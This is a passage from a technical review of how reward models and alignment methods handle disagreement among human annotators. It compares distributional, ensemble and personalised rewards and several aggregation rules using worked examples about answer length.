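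The sizes of the gaps support this. One rating model's scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed on a winner and by 0.86 when most of them called a tie. The average gap was 1.22 for diverging pairs and 1.34 for those with significant preferences on both sides.

Language models acting as judges are similarly decisive. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge the instructions used for Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark, and counted how often it named a winner instead of a tie. On MultiPref, it named a winner in 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones, but in 42.6% of pairs that annotators had mostly called a tie. The judge could therefore recognise when two answers were equally good, but not when people disagreed about which was better. The result on HelpSteer2 was less clear. The judge named a winner in 57.3% of diverging pairs, 7 percentage points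 less than in agreed ones, but in 65.0% of the diverging pairs with significant preferences on both sides.

Many pairs that annotators disagree on still have a majority preference, so naming a winner isn't always a mistake. But it can make a benchmark unfair to models that follow a reasonable minority policy. When annotators were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On prompts with a missing detail, a judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to answers that asked the user what they meant.

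### Why keeping every vote is not enough

Many developers reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's choice before training. A three-to-one split then looks the same as a unanimous vote. In the 60/40 example, with enough annotators, the majority would almost always choose the long answer, and the reward gap would grow without limit as more were added. Training on every vote is clearly better in this respect because it keeps the gap at 0.14.

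It also made Zhang and colleagues' reward models less confident. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, the average probability that the Bradley–Terry model gave the response it preferred fell from 0.79 to 0.67. But that probability also fell on pairs that annotators agreed were ties, from 0.66 to 0.58, and the model got no better at detecting disagreement.

A reward model that fit every vote perfectly would have done better, because it would give an evenly split pair a reward gap of zero and a unanimous pair a large gap. The reward models must therefore have failed to learn which new pairs would divide people. One reason may be that each answer gets a single score. If annotators prefer longer answers on average, the reward rises with length. A pair with a big difference in length then gets a big gap, even though that difference is also one of the most likely reasons for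 annotators to disagree.

Even a perfect fit would leave out information that the developer needs. Each vote from a new person has a 53.6% chance of going to the long answer both in the 60/40 population and in one where everybody values the long answer 0.14 more than the short one. No number of these votes on the pair can distinguish the two populations, yet the average user is better off with the short answer in the first and the long one in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, when people choose without noise, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to Bradley–Terry and other models in which the probability of a choice changes smoothly with the rewards.

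The pooled data omits which votes came from the same person, which would help tell the two populations apart. If each user judged the pair twice, and the two votes were independent given the user's lasting tastes, users in the 60/40 population would choose the same answer both times in 86% of cases, compared with 50% in the other population. Shirali and colleagues show that linking two votes by each annotator is enough for an approximate correction to DPO.

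### The case for pooling

Pooling needs only one reward model and one policy, works with existing anonymous datasets, and doesn't require storing a record of each user's tastes. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues against pooling but sets out the main points in its favour: current models already serve hundreds of millions of people reasonably well, separate models for each user would need more computing power and data, and a model that behaves the same way for everyone is easier to audit and hold to shared standards.

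Where people agree, a pooled reward loses nothing by ignoring who voted, and it benefits from everyone's votes, as the InstructGPT results with new labelers suggest. Pooling can also work when people disagree. Shirali and colleagues relabelled a public dataset with votes from three simulated groups, which preferred long, short and medium-length conversations respectively. An ordinary reward model trained on the anonymous votes ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the groups' average reward. Training on labels that all three groups had agreed on raised this only to 93.9%. DPO did much worse, at 67.4% with the anonymous votes and 71.7% with the agreed labels, so how well a method learns from its data can matter more than whether it pools the votes.

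For length, pooling gets the direction wrong only if the population is lopsided, as in the 60/40 example, where the smaller group cares much more than the larger one. If people's tastes are spread evenly around the average, the majority and the average favour the same answer. Chen and colleagues' estimates from PRISM would give the pooled reward the right direction, but the estimates assume that tastes follow a symmetric bell curve, so they can't rule out a small group that strongly dislikes long answers.

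Giving less weight to extreme preferences can also be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that maximising average utility could let a few people with extreme views decide the outcome, and the Borda count limits their influence.

Gârbacea replies that general satisfaction hides the people whom pooling serves badly. Users who have never tried a model adapted to them can't know what they are missing, and someone with minority tastes in length, formality and technical detail gets an answer that is unsuitable in all three. This is a fair objection to pooling, but it applies equally to a single policy trained on the average utility. In the 60/40 example, such a policy would write short answers 98% of the time, which would badly serve the 60% who like detail.

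## Reward models that keep the disagreement

A single score can't show that an answer pleases some people and annoys others. Researchers have tried to keep this information in two ways. A distributional reward model predicts a spread of scores for each answer, so a developer can see how much opinions differ but not who holds them. A personal reward model predicts the score a particular user would give. Distributional models usually learn from several people's votes on the same pair of answers, and most personal models learn from several votes by the same person.

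### Predicting a spread of scores

After finding that ordinary reward models couldn't spot diverging pairs, Zhang and colleagues trained one that predicts a bell curve for each answer, with mean μ and standard deviation s. An annotator's view of answer A compared with answer B is then a random draw from another bell curve:

r_A − r_B ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ·s_A·s_B).

The second entry is the variance of the difference. It includes the correlation ρ because someone who likes one of two similar answers will probably like the other too. During training, Zhang and colleagues set ρ to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant between 0 and 1, so more ties lower the variance.

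Fixed cut-points turn each draw into a label. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Suppose the long necklace answer leads by 0.5 on average and ρ is zero. The predicted labels then depend on the spread:

| Standard deviation of each answer's reward | Long, significantly | Long, slightly | Tie | Short, slightly | Short, significantly |
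|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1% | 49% | 49% | 1% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 24% | 26% | 26% | 16% | 8% |

The average lead is the same in both rows, but only the second row contains people who significantly prefer the short answer. The training loss compares these predictions with the actual votes:

Σ q_k log(q_k/p_k),

where q_k is the share of annotators who gave label k and p_k is the predicted share. This is the KL distance between the two sets of shares, and it is zero when they match.

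Zhang and colleagues flag pairs likely to divide people by computing |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(s_A + s_B), with λ tuned on 500 separate pairs. A low value means the average lead is small relative to the spread. They also trained a five-class model on HelpSteer2 to predict what share of annotators will give an answer each rating from 1 to 5. This model flags answers when the product of the predicted shares of 1s and 5s is large. The product peaks at 0.25, when half the annotators give a 1 and half give a 5.

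| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority votes | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and variance, trained only on which answer won | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, trained on label shares | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five classes | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The second row uses Siththaranjan and colleagues' earlier loss, which ignores ties and the strength of preferences. Training on the full labels made the mean-and-variance model better at flagging disagreement and much more accurate, so that it matched Bradley–Terry's accuracy.

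An AUROC of 0.615 is still low for practical use. A developer who accepts false alarms on 10% of the non-diverging pairs would catch about 19% of the diverging ones, and only about one in five flagged pairs would be diverging. These estimates assume that the flagging scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, and that 11% of pairs have significant preferences on both sides, as in MultiPref. That is accurate enough for deciding which pairs to send to more annotators, but not for replacing their votes.

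Some of the errors may come from how the model handles correlation. The flagging score leaves out ρ, so two nearly identical answers can look divisive if people disagree about both, even though nobody would mind which one they got. Also, ρ can't be negative, although people who like a long answer may well dislike a short one for the same reason.

The bell curve also can't represent two camps. In the earlier 60/40 example, everyone's preference is strong enough to count as significant, so a bell curve fitted to the labels would put about 60% of its area on the long answer's side. Its mean would therefore favour the long answer, although the average user is better off with the short one. The large spread would at least show that annotators disagree. A five-class model could represent both camps, but it needs ratings as well as comparisons.

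Zhang and colleagues used the five-class model to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to real users' requests. They averaged the flagging score over answers from five leading models and read the 50 highest-scoring prompts. In 21 of them, some answers complied and others refused, and the judge preferred the complying answer every time. Another eight were ambiguous. In six of these, one model had asked the user for clarification, and that answer lost in five of the six cases. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from general benchmarks.

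### Why votes alone leave the spread open

The cut-points do more than make use of extra labels. If a dataset records only which answer won, a mean-and-variance model (with ρ left out) predicts

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point. Doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves this probability unchanged. A 60% vote for the long answer fits an average lead of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 1 for the difference, but it fits a lead of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 10 equally well. More votes wouldn't help. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that this problem affects every model of this kind.

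Because people only compare answers to the same prompt, the multiplier can differ from one prompt to the next. A spread of 2 for a necklace answer and 1 for a mortgage answer therefore doesn't mean that people disagree more about the necklace answer. Zhang and colleagues' cut-points fix the scale, because doubling the scores and spreads would predict fewer ties. But most public preference datasets don't record ties or how strong a preference was.

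Fang and colleagues fix the scale with coarse quality labels for single answers, which they call anchors. Each label places the answer below a lower threshold τ₁, between the two thresholds, or above an upper threshold τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the answer's value exceeds each threshold, and let z₁ and z₂ be the corresponding points on the standard bell curve, so that Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂. Then

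s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂), μ = τ₁ + s·z₁.

Suppose 0 is the threshold for an acceptable answer and 1 is the threshold for a good one. If 69% of people find the long necklace answer acceptable and 50% find it good, then z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 0, which gives s = 2 and μ = 1. If 98% find the short answer acceptable and 50% find it good, then z₁ is about 2, which gives s = 0.5 and μ = 1. The two answers have the same average value, but opinions about the long one are four times as spread out.

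The training loss is the error in predicting the vote shares plus a constant times the error in predicting these labels. Fang and colleagues trained reward models with 3 billion parameters on MultiPref and tested them on RewardBench. The versions with anchors were 78% to 82% accurate, compared with 72% for Bradley–Terry trained on vote shares and 76% when it was trained on majority votes. On another benchmark, PPE-P, a version with anchors scored 58.2%, below the 59.3% for Bradley–Terry trained on vote shares. Without anchors, the predicted spread was closely correlated with the predicted mean and so added little information. Anchors weakened this correlation.

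However, the anchors in these experiments came from models rather than people. Fang and colleagues took scores from a Skywork reward model or from DeepSeek models acting as judges, and set the thresholds at fixed percentiles of those scores. Some of the gain on RewardBench may therefore come from copying a stronger model's judgments. Each answer also got only one label, although the formula requires the share of people who find it acceptable. The learned spread may partly measure how hard the label is to predict, and any length bias in the labelling model can pass into the means. Asking several annotators whether each answer is acceptable and whether it is good would be a better test.

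A reliable spread would allow cautious optimization. Instead of training on the mean, a developer can use the reward at a low percentile:

r_q = μ + Φ⁻¹(q)·s.

At the tenth percentile, this is μ − 1.28s. The long necklace answer then scores −1.56 and the short one 0.36, although their means are equal. Fang and colleagues used their reward models to pick the best of several answers to each of 500 prompts, and lower percentiles gave better results. In PPO training, the models with anchors remained stable, while the model without anchors and the model trained on majority votes soon led the policy to exploit their errors. A separate reward model gave each answer a single score, so the experiment doesn't show that cautious selection pleased a wider range of people. Cautious selection could also work as a hidden length penalty, because if opinions differ more about long answers, using a low percentile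 will lower their scores even for users who like detail.

### Several rewards that split as annotators do

A developer can also represent disagreement with several reward models that rank answers differently. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give each reward model j a weight α_j, with the weights adding up to one, and let the models vote:

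p̂(A beats B) = Σ α_j · 1[r_j(A) > r_j(B)].

The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if these vote shares match the annotators' shares. If 75% of annotators prefer the long necklace answer, reward models with 75% of the weight should score it higher. Halpern and colleagues measure the error as the average of (p̂ − p)², where p is the share of annotators who prefer A.

Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt with known vote shares, but a small ensemble can be approximately calibrated. If k annotators are drawn at random and their preferences are used as the ensemble, the expected squared error on each pair is p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of all annotators who prefer the first response. This is at most 1/(4k), so some set of 25 reward functions has an average squared error of 0.01 or less, which corresponds to a typical error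 of about 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove a bound of this form, with the number of reward functions growing in proportion to one over the average squared error.

Their training method adds one reward model at a time. The first learns the vote shares. Each later one learns what the ensemble still gets wrong, by minimising the average of

(p − p̂ − σ(r(A) − r(B)))²,

where p̂ comes from the earlier models. If they all favour the long answer and only 75% of annotators do, the remainder is −0.25, which pushes the new model to score the short answer higher. The method then recalculates all the weights.

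On four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, ensembles of two to four reward models had lower calibration error than any single model limited to one vote per pair. The improvement levelled off at about six models. The single-model baseline is easy to beat because one vote can only represent a share of 0% or 100%. A Bradley–Terry model can predict 75% for a pair, so it could match the vote shares without an ensemble. The ensemble's advantage is that a developer can train a separate policy with each reward model, then show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or pick one at random according to the ensemble's weights.

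Calibration on pairs also reveals little about who prefers what. Suppose annotators split evenly between a long and a short answer on each of two prompts. In one ensemble, one reward model scores the long answer higher on both prompts, and the other scores the short answer higher on both. In a second ensemble, one reward model scores the long answer higher only on the first prompt, and the other does so only on the second. Both ensembles are perfectly calibrated to the votes, but only the first includes a model that consistently favors length. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit. Their method works without annotator identities, and they don't claim that the reward models correspond to actual groups of people.

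A calibrated ensemble might also include a reward model with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that removing such outliers does little harm to calibration, but on data as divided as MultiPref the theorem does little to exclude extreme models. On average, only 63% of MultiPref's annotators side with the majority, so even the best single reward model disagrees with a random annotator at least 37% of the time. Under the theorem's strictest definition, a model is an outlier if its disagreement rate exceeds twice the lowest possible rate plus three times the square root of the calibration error. With an error of 0.01, that threshold is at least 104%, so no reward model could be an outlier.

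### Varying how strongly people prefer

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, change DPO to allow for some choices expressing stronger preferences than others. Besides weighting the KL penalty, β in DPO determines how consistently annotators should choose the answer with the higher implicit reward. MixDPO treats β as a random quantity and learns its distribution together with the policy:

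loss = −log E_β[σ(β·Δ)],

where Δ is the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. With β fixed at 0.1, a Δ of 30 predicts that 95% of people will choose the preferred answer. If β is 0.02 in half of the comparisons and 0.18 in the other half, the prediction drops to 82%, although the average β is the same.

MixDPO accounts for differences in how strongly people prefer an answer, but not in which answer they prefer. Because β is always positive, the answer with the higher implicit reward is always the more likely choice, so MixDPO can't represent someone who prefers the short answer when most people prefer the long one. It also learns one distribution of β for the whole dataset, so it can't flag particular pairs. But it needs only ordinary comparisons and trains a single policy.

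Imai and colleagues report that MixDPO improved overall performance by 11.2 points over DPO with a language model of 2.8 billion parameters. On PRISM, the gap in log probability between preferred and rejected answers also grew, as measured by an average that weights all demographic groups equally. But a larger gap doesn't necessarily mean that the policy ranks more pairs correctly. If training lowers the typical β, the policy needs a larger gap to predict the same choices.

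### Inferring a user from past choices

None of these methods predicts what a particular user wants. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced a method for doing so, called VPL, with an example in which some users want detailed answers and others want concise ones. VPL describes each user by a list of numbers, z, that nobody observes directly. A neural network called the encoder reads a few of the user's past choices and returns a probability distribution over z. The reward model then takes z as an extra input:

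P(A beats B | z) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z)).

Training the encoder and the reward model together maximises

E[log P(choices | z)] − KL(q(z | past choices) ‖ p(z)),

where q is the encoder's distribution and p is a fixed distribution shared by all users. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps the encoder from inventing a very specific description of each user on thin evidence. When q remains wide after several choices, the developer can ask the user about another pair, chosen to narrow it down.

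Comparisons don't put different users' rewards on a common scale. If one user's rewards range from −10 to 10 and another's from −1 to 1, training one policy for both can become unstable. Poddar and colleagues keep everyone's scores within the same bounds with a classifier that predicts which of two answers a user would choose.

The second term can also cause VPL to fail. If the reward model predicts most choices well without z, the encoder can minimise the KL term by returning the same distribution for everyone, and the personalisation disappears. This is known as posterior collapse. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) report observing it in simulated control tasks and cite earlier work that also found it. They add that VPL needs the same number of choices from every new user, because its encoder takes an input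 of fixed size.

### Shared reward functions with personal weights

*LoRe* uses a simpler description of each user. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, train a small set of reward functions that all users share, and give each user i a weight for each function:

r_i(x, y) = w_i1·R_1(x, y) + w_i2·R_2(x, y) + … + w_iB·R_B(x, y).

Training fits the functions and the weights together, using the Bradley–Terry loss on each person's choices. For a new user, the developer keeps the functions fixed and fits only the B weights. In LoRe, the weights can't be negative and must add up to one. If one function rises with length, it can't have a negative weight for a user who dislikes long answers, so the set needs another function that favours short ones. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) removes this restriction, so the same function can count for or against an answer.

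With length as one of the functions, a few choices can be enough to tell whether a new user likes or dislikes it. Suppose 9% of users dislike length, the share implied by Chen and colleagues' estimates from PRISM. A new user compares two equally good answers whose lengths differ enough to create a reward gap of 2, favoring the short answer for someone who dislikes length and the long answer for someone who likes it. Someone who dislikes length picks the short answer 88% of the time, and someone who likes length picks it 12% of the time. One choice of the short answer raises the probability that this user dislikes length from 9% to 42%. A second raises it to 84% and a third to 98%.

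These numbers depend on strong tastes and well-chosen pairs. If taste moved the gap by only 0.2, a user who dislikes length would pick the short answer just 55% of the time. It would then take more than 100 choices, on average, to raise the probability from 9% to 50%. LoRe fits weights instead of updating probabilities, but it relies on the same evidence. This may help explain why requests for shorter or longer answers added so little to Chen and colleagues' predictions of individual choices.

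Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with VPL and with a single Bradley–Terry model for all users. The table shows accuracy for users who weren't in the training data.

| Users | Choices available per new user | Bradley–Terry | VPL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulated users with very different tastes (PersonalLLM) | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| 20 people who compared summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
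| 643 PRISM participants | About 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 71.0% |

The simulated result is the least informative. Each PersonalLLM user is a weighted average of ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. The result shows that LoRe can recover this structure from a few choices, but not that people's tastes have it. On both datasets with real people, VPL did worse than a single reward shared by everyone.

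LoRe improved modestly on the Reddit summaries, by 2.4 points when the shared functions had learned from 150 choices per person and by 6.2 points with 100. The gain was larger with 100 because the ordinary model was weaker with less data. The 10-point gain on PRISM is surprisingly large for only four choices per person. *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) considers PRISM suitable for evaluation but not for training, because PRISM has at most six preference pairs per person. The gain may be large because PRISM participants differ more from one another than people who judge summaries by shared instructions. Some of it may also come from LoRe's restrictions on the weights, which could make its predictions more stable for everybody. Giving each new user another person's weights would show how much of the gain depends on users having their own.

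Once the shared functions exist, refitting the weights takes little work, so a developer can also update them as a user's tastes change. Freedman does this for whole populations, using simulated annotators who hold the values of different centuries. But fixed functions can't represent a taste that was missing from the original data. For example, if all the training answers had been about the same length, none of the functions would measure length, and refitting the weights couldn't fix that.

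### Simulated people

Real datasets contain so few choices per person that many researchers use simulated users instead. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier methods, including VPL, were tested on disagreements whose causes and frequencies the researchers had chosen. Simulated users who always prefer either long or short answers are much easier to tell apart than people whose length preferences are weak and vary by question.

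Tang and colleagues tried to make simulation more realistic by basing it on 50 famous people, with 200 preference pairs for each. GPT-4 guessed which answer each person would prefer, and human checkers agreed with its guesses 78% of the time. This shows that outsiders find the guesses plausible, but the famous people themselves might have chosen differently.

The same study tested whether a language model can describe a user after seeing some of that user's choices. Tang and colleagues compared each description with a reference that GPT-4 had written when given the person's name, and measured how much their wording overlapped. Descriptions by a model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.23 against the right person's reference and 0.22 against a random person's. GPT-4's descriptions scored 0.29 and 0.26, respectively. So the models could infer little about a user from a few choices, even when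 the personalities were clearly defined.

### Personal rewards from anonymous votes

Training LoRe or VPL requires knowing which choices came from the same person, but not who that person is. Poddar and colleagues note that developers already have this information when they collect choices in batches. A random code for each session would therefore be enough, and would reveal less than a permanent user profile. Serving the user later raises a bigger privacy problem, because the developer has to store the weights with an account. A weight for length reveals little about someone, but weights learned from PRISM participants' conversations about controversial topics could reveal their politics.

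Kalra and colleagues try to learn the shared directions of preference without any links between votes. Their method, P3L, turns each option into a list of numbers φ and subtracts the list for the rejected option from the list for the chosen one. Principal component analysis then finds the directions along which these differences vary most. Each direction may describe a taste or its opposite, so P3L keeps both versions. For length, one would favour long answers and the other short ones. A new user makes a few choices, and the method gives each direction w_i a weight proportional to

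exp(average of log σ(w_i · (φ_chosen − φ_rejected))).

Directions that predict the user's choices get larger weights. The method accepts any number of choices. Kalra and colleagues report that it predicted preferences more accurately than VPL and took less compute to train.

They tested it on simulated driving and robot tasks, so its value for language models is still unknown. It also may not find what people disagree about. Swapping the chosen and rejected options only reverses the sign of the difference between them, and principal component analysis ignores that sign except when it subtracts the average. The directions therefore depend mainly on how the options differ, not on how people voted. If answers vary widely in length, length will probably be one of the directions even if everybody prefers short answers. The method then has to infer from the new user's own choices whether length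 matters to them, and the anonymous votes contribute little.

### What a personal reward may learn

The fewer choices a personal reward model is trained on, the more easily it can learn the wrong preference. Suppose a user makes four choices, each time picking an answer that is both longer and more supportive of the user's opinion. A preference for detail and a preference for agreement would explain these choices equally well. If the reward model learns the preference for agreement, training on its scores will produce flattery.

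A pooled reward has some protection against creating echo chambers, because people on opposite sides of an argument favour opposite answers and their votes partly cancel out. A personal reward keeps whatever each person liked. Gârbacea, who supports personalisation, lists filter bubbles and psychological manipulation among its risks. Halpern and colleagues use a small ensemble instead of a separate reward for every user, partly to avoid echo chambers.

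A user's weights can also reflect how the votes were collected. Someone who tends to click the first answer on the screen may seem to have a taste for whatever those answers had in common. Random ordering removes this effect over hundreds of votes, but not reliably over four. A developer can reduce this error by starting each new user at the population's average weights and moving away from them only as evidence accumulates. This protects users with ordinary tastes, but users with unusual tastes must make more choices before they see different answers.

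Gârbacea recommends keeping safety limits the same for everyone and personalising only within them. Shared reward functions could do something similar for style, with weights for length, format and technical depth varying by user while correctness counts equally for all. This requires knowing what each function measures, and Freedman notes that learned functions are not inherently interpretable. For length, a developer can avoid this problem by defining the function directly from the word count and fitting only its weight to each user.

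## Training one model for users who disagree

Personal rewards don't help when the developer doesn't know who is asking, or when many people will read the same answer. One policy then has to serve everyone, so the developer needs a rule for settling conflicts between users' preferences.

The 60/40 example shows how much depends on the rule. There, 60% of users value the long answer 2 more than the short one, and 40% value it 4 less. Let p be the probability that the policy writes the long answer. Depending on the rule, p can be anything from 0 to 1. (Unless stated otherwise, these calculations leave out the KL penalty.)

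### The highest average utility

Shirali and colleagues argue for maximising the average reward over users, minus the usual KL penalty. In the example, the long answer lowers average utility by 0.4, so p = 0.

Shirali and colleagues start from the fact that comparisons don't determine the zero point of anyone's rewards. Moving one group's zero point changes every answer's average by the same amount, so the answer with the highest average stays the same. A rule that compares the levels of different groups' rewards may choose a different answer after such a move. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the users' rewards (plus a constant) ranks answers the same way for every set of rewards that fits the votes. Equal weights are then the natural choice.

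Anonymous votes can't reveal the average, so the developer needs more information about the voters. One option is to link pairs of votes by the same person. Ordinary DPO predicts that a share σ(h) of votes will go to the long answer, where h is the gap in implicit reward. The corrected version adds a term for differences between users:

predicted share = σ(h) + (α/2) · σ″(h) · V.

Here V is the variance of the reward gap across users, σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function, and α sets the strength of the correction. The developer estimates V from how often one person makes the same choice twice. In the 60/40 example, one person asked twice would pick the long answer both times in 47% of cases, while two different people would both pick it in 29%.

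The correction is only approximate. With the example's true average gap of −0.4 and true variance of 8.64, ordinary DPO's formula predicts that the long answer will get 40% of the votes, while the corrected formula with α = 1 predicts 61%. The actual share is 53.6%, so the correction overshoots and reduces the error by a little less than half.

Another option is to get a vote from every type of user on every pair, and train only on pairs where they all agree. Suppose there are five equally large types, three that like detail and two that like brevity. The odds of a unanimous vote for the long answer against a unanimous vote for the short one are

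exp(2 + 2 + 2 − 4 − 4) = exp(−2).

The exponent is five times the average gap, so a DPO loss that multiplies h by five recovers the average exactly. But these five types would agree in only about one in 540 rounds of voting. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reaches the right answer must discard the rounds in which the types disagree. To avoid this, they suggest fitting a reward to each type, relabelling the comparisons with the average reward, and running ordinary DPO on the new labels.

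Another test of the correction used a small artificial world with 40 possible answers and three groups with different favourites. Ordinary DPO favoured answers between the extremes, although average utility was highest on either side. With α = 1, the corrected policy favoured the answers with higher average utility, and larger values of α strengthened the effect.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) simplifies the optimization for cases where each user's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. A policy's average utility then depends only on the average features of its answers, so finding the best policy is a linear optimization problem. The paper compares the welfare effects of different rules using real people's preferences about kidney allocation, food distribution, trolley problems and language models' answers.

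The main objection to maximising the average is that a majority may never get what it wants. In the example, 60% of users always receive the answer they like less, because the minority dislikes long answers more strongly than the majority prefers them. That result also depends on comparing utilities between people. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of rule is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

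### The worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed maximising the average reward of whichever group is worst off:

max over π of { min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }.

The developer starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts that person's choices, and refits each model to its own annotators. The developer repeats the assignment and refitting until the groups settle, then trains the policy with PPO. Before each update, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and uses that group's reward model for the update. If the groups and rewards are correct and training succeeds, the worst-off group's average reward, minus the KL penalty, is as high as any policy could make it.

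In the first experiment, GPT-2 continued film reviews for two simulated groups. One group, 80% of the users, wanted positive reviews, and the other 20% wanted short ones. Training on a pooled reward produced positive but wordy text, while max-min training produced text that was both positive and short. This is an easy test because one review can satisfy both groups.

In the second, GPT-4 played users with opposed tastes. When one group was ten times as large as the other, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices with 71.6% accuracy and the minority's with 42.0%. A max-min policy built on Tülu 2 with 7 billion parameters beat the starting model in 57.5% of comparisons judged by the majority's taste and 60.0% judged by the minority's. The pooled policy trained on the ten-to-one data won 55.1% and 45.1%. But the max-min policy's training data had equal numbers of both groups, so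 it is fairer to compare it with a pooled policy trained on an equal mix, which won 56.0% and 52.0%. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the difference between these two policies could be chance.

A more basic problem is that the max-min result depends on where each group's zero is set. Suppose the short answer counts as zero for everyone. The group that likes detail then gets 2p and the group that likes brevity gets −4p. The second group gets less than the first whenever p is above zero, so the max-min choice is p = 0.

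Now let each group assign zero utility to the answer it likes least. The detail group still gets 2p, but the brevity group gets 4(1 − p). These are equal at p = 2/3, so training raises p below that point, where the detail group is worse off, and lowers it above that point, where the brevity group is worse off. Rescaling each group's utilities to run from 0 to 1 would give p = 1/2, but it would also change the predicted votes, because both groups would then have preferences of the same strength.

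Both choices of zero fit the votes equally well, so the designer has to pick one and justify the choice. Asking people whether each answer is acceptable would give everyone a common reference point, though some people may have stricter standards than others.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) avoids the question by comparing groups on their DPO loss, which doesn't depend on the zero. A constant χ between 0 and 1 trades off the average loss against the worst group's loss:

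(1 − χ) Σ μ_g L_g + χ max_g L_g,

where L_g is the loss on group g's comparisons and μ_g is the group's weight.

This rule can leave the policy where it started. If the two answers are the only pair in the data and start out equally likely, both groups have the same loss. Making the long answer more likely raises the loss for users who like brevity, and making it less likely raises the loss for the others. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, any χ above about 0.07 keeps p at 1/2. Another problem is that the loss measures how well the policy predicts a group's votes, not how satisfied its members are. A group that votes inconsistently will have a high loss whatever the policy does, and may therefore dominate training.

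### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, works with win rates instead of scores. It looks for the policy π that does best against its toughest opponent:

max over π of { min over π′ of P(an answer from π beats an answer from π′) }.

The developer trains a model to read two answers together and predict how often people would prefer the first. The policy then trains against an opponent that is also improving. At the solution, no other policy wins more than half of its comparisons with it. (Voting theorists call this solution a maximal lottery.)

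With two answers, only the overall win rate matters. The long answer wins 53.6% of comparisons in the 60/40 example, so a policy that sometimes writes the short answer loses slightly to one that never does. Without a KL penalty, the best policy therefore always writes the long answer (p = 1).

The policy from Nash learning mixes answers only when no single answer beats all the others. Suppose three equally large groups rank three lengths as short–medium–long, medium–long–short and long–short–medium. Short beats medium, medium beats long and long beats short, each by two to one. The policy would then produce each length a third of the time. A pooled reward would give all three lengths the same score, so training on it would leave the reference model's mix of lengths unchanged.

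Nash learning comes with a guarantee on average utility, even though it never estimates utilities. As noted earlier, its distortion is never worse than D, which is also the best guarantee any method can give from one comparison per user. Gölz and colleagues derive the guarantee from one inequality. If a user values two answers at u and v, both between 0 and 1, then the first answer's chance of winning minus its chance of losing satisfies

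2σ(k(u − v)) − 1 ≤ (k/2) · (u − v/D),

where k again sets how reliably votes follow utilities. Let the Nash policy write the first answer and the policy with the highest average utility write the second. The Nash policy wins at least as often as it loses, so the left side is zero or more on average. The right side must be too, which means that the Nash policy delivers at least 1/D of the best average utility.

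In the example, D is about 2.07, so the ratio of 1.33 from always writing the long answer is within the bound, though no mixture of the two answers does worse. The bound also holds under a KL limit and for any choice of pairs to compare, as long as the data cover every pair. RLHF and DPO don't have this guarantee.

The rule's weakness is its sensitivity to small majorities. Moving the win rate from 49.9% to 50.1% would switch p from 0 to 1. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) addresses errors in the estimated win rates by optimizing for the worst case among all win rates close to the estimates. With 500 votes, the long answer's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 58%. A worst-case rule over that range, without a KL penalty, would write the long answer about 90% of the time instead of always. In the paper's summarisation experiments, language-model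 judges preferred the robust policy to an ordinary Nash policy in five of six configurations. The paper doesn't claim that robustness protects minorities, and in this example the minority's preferred answer would still appear only about 10% of the time.

### Answers in proportion to support

If 60% of users prefer the long answer, a proportional rule sets p = 0.6. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to do this with anonymous comparisons, without knowing who belongs to which group.

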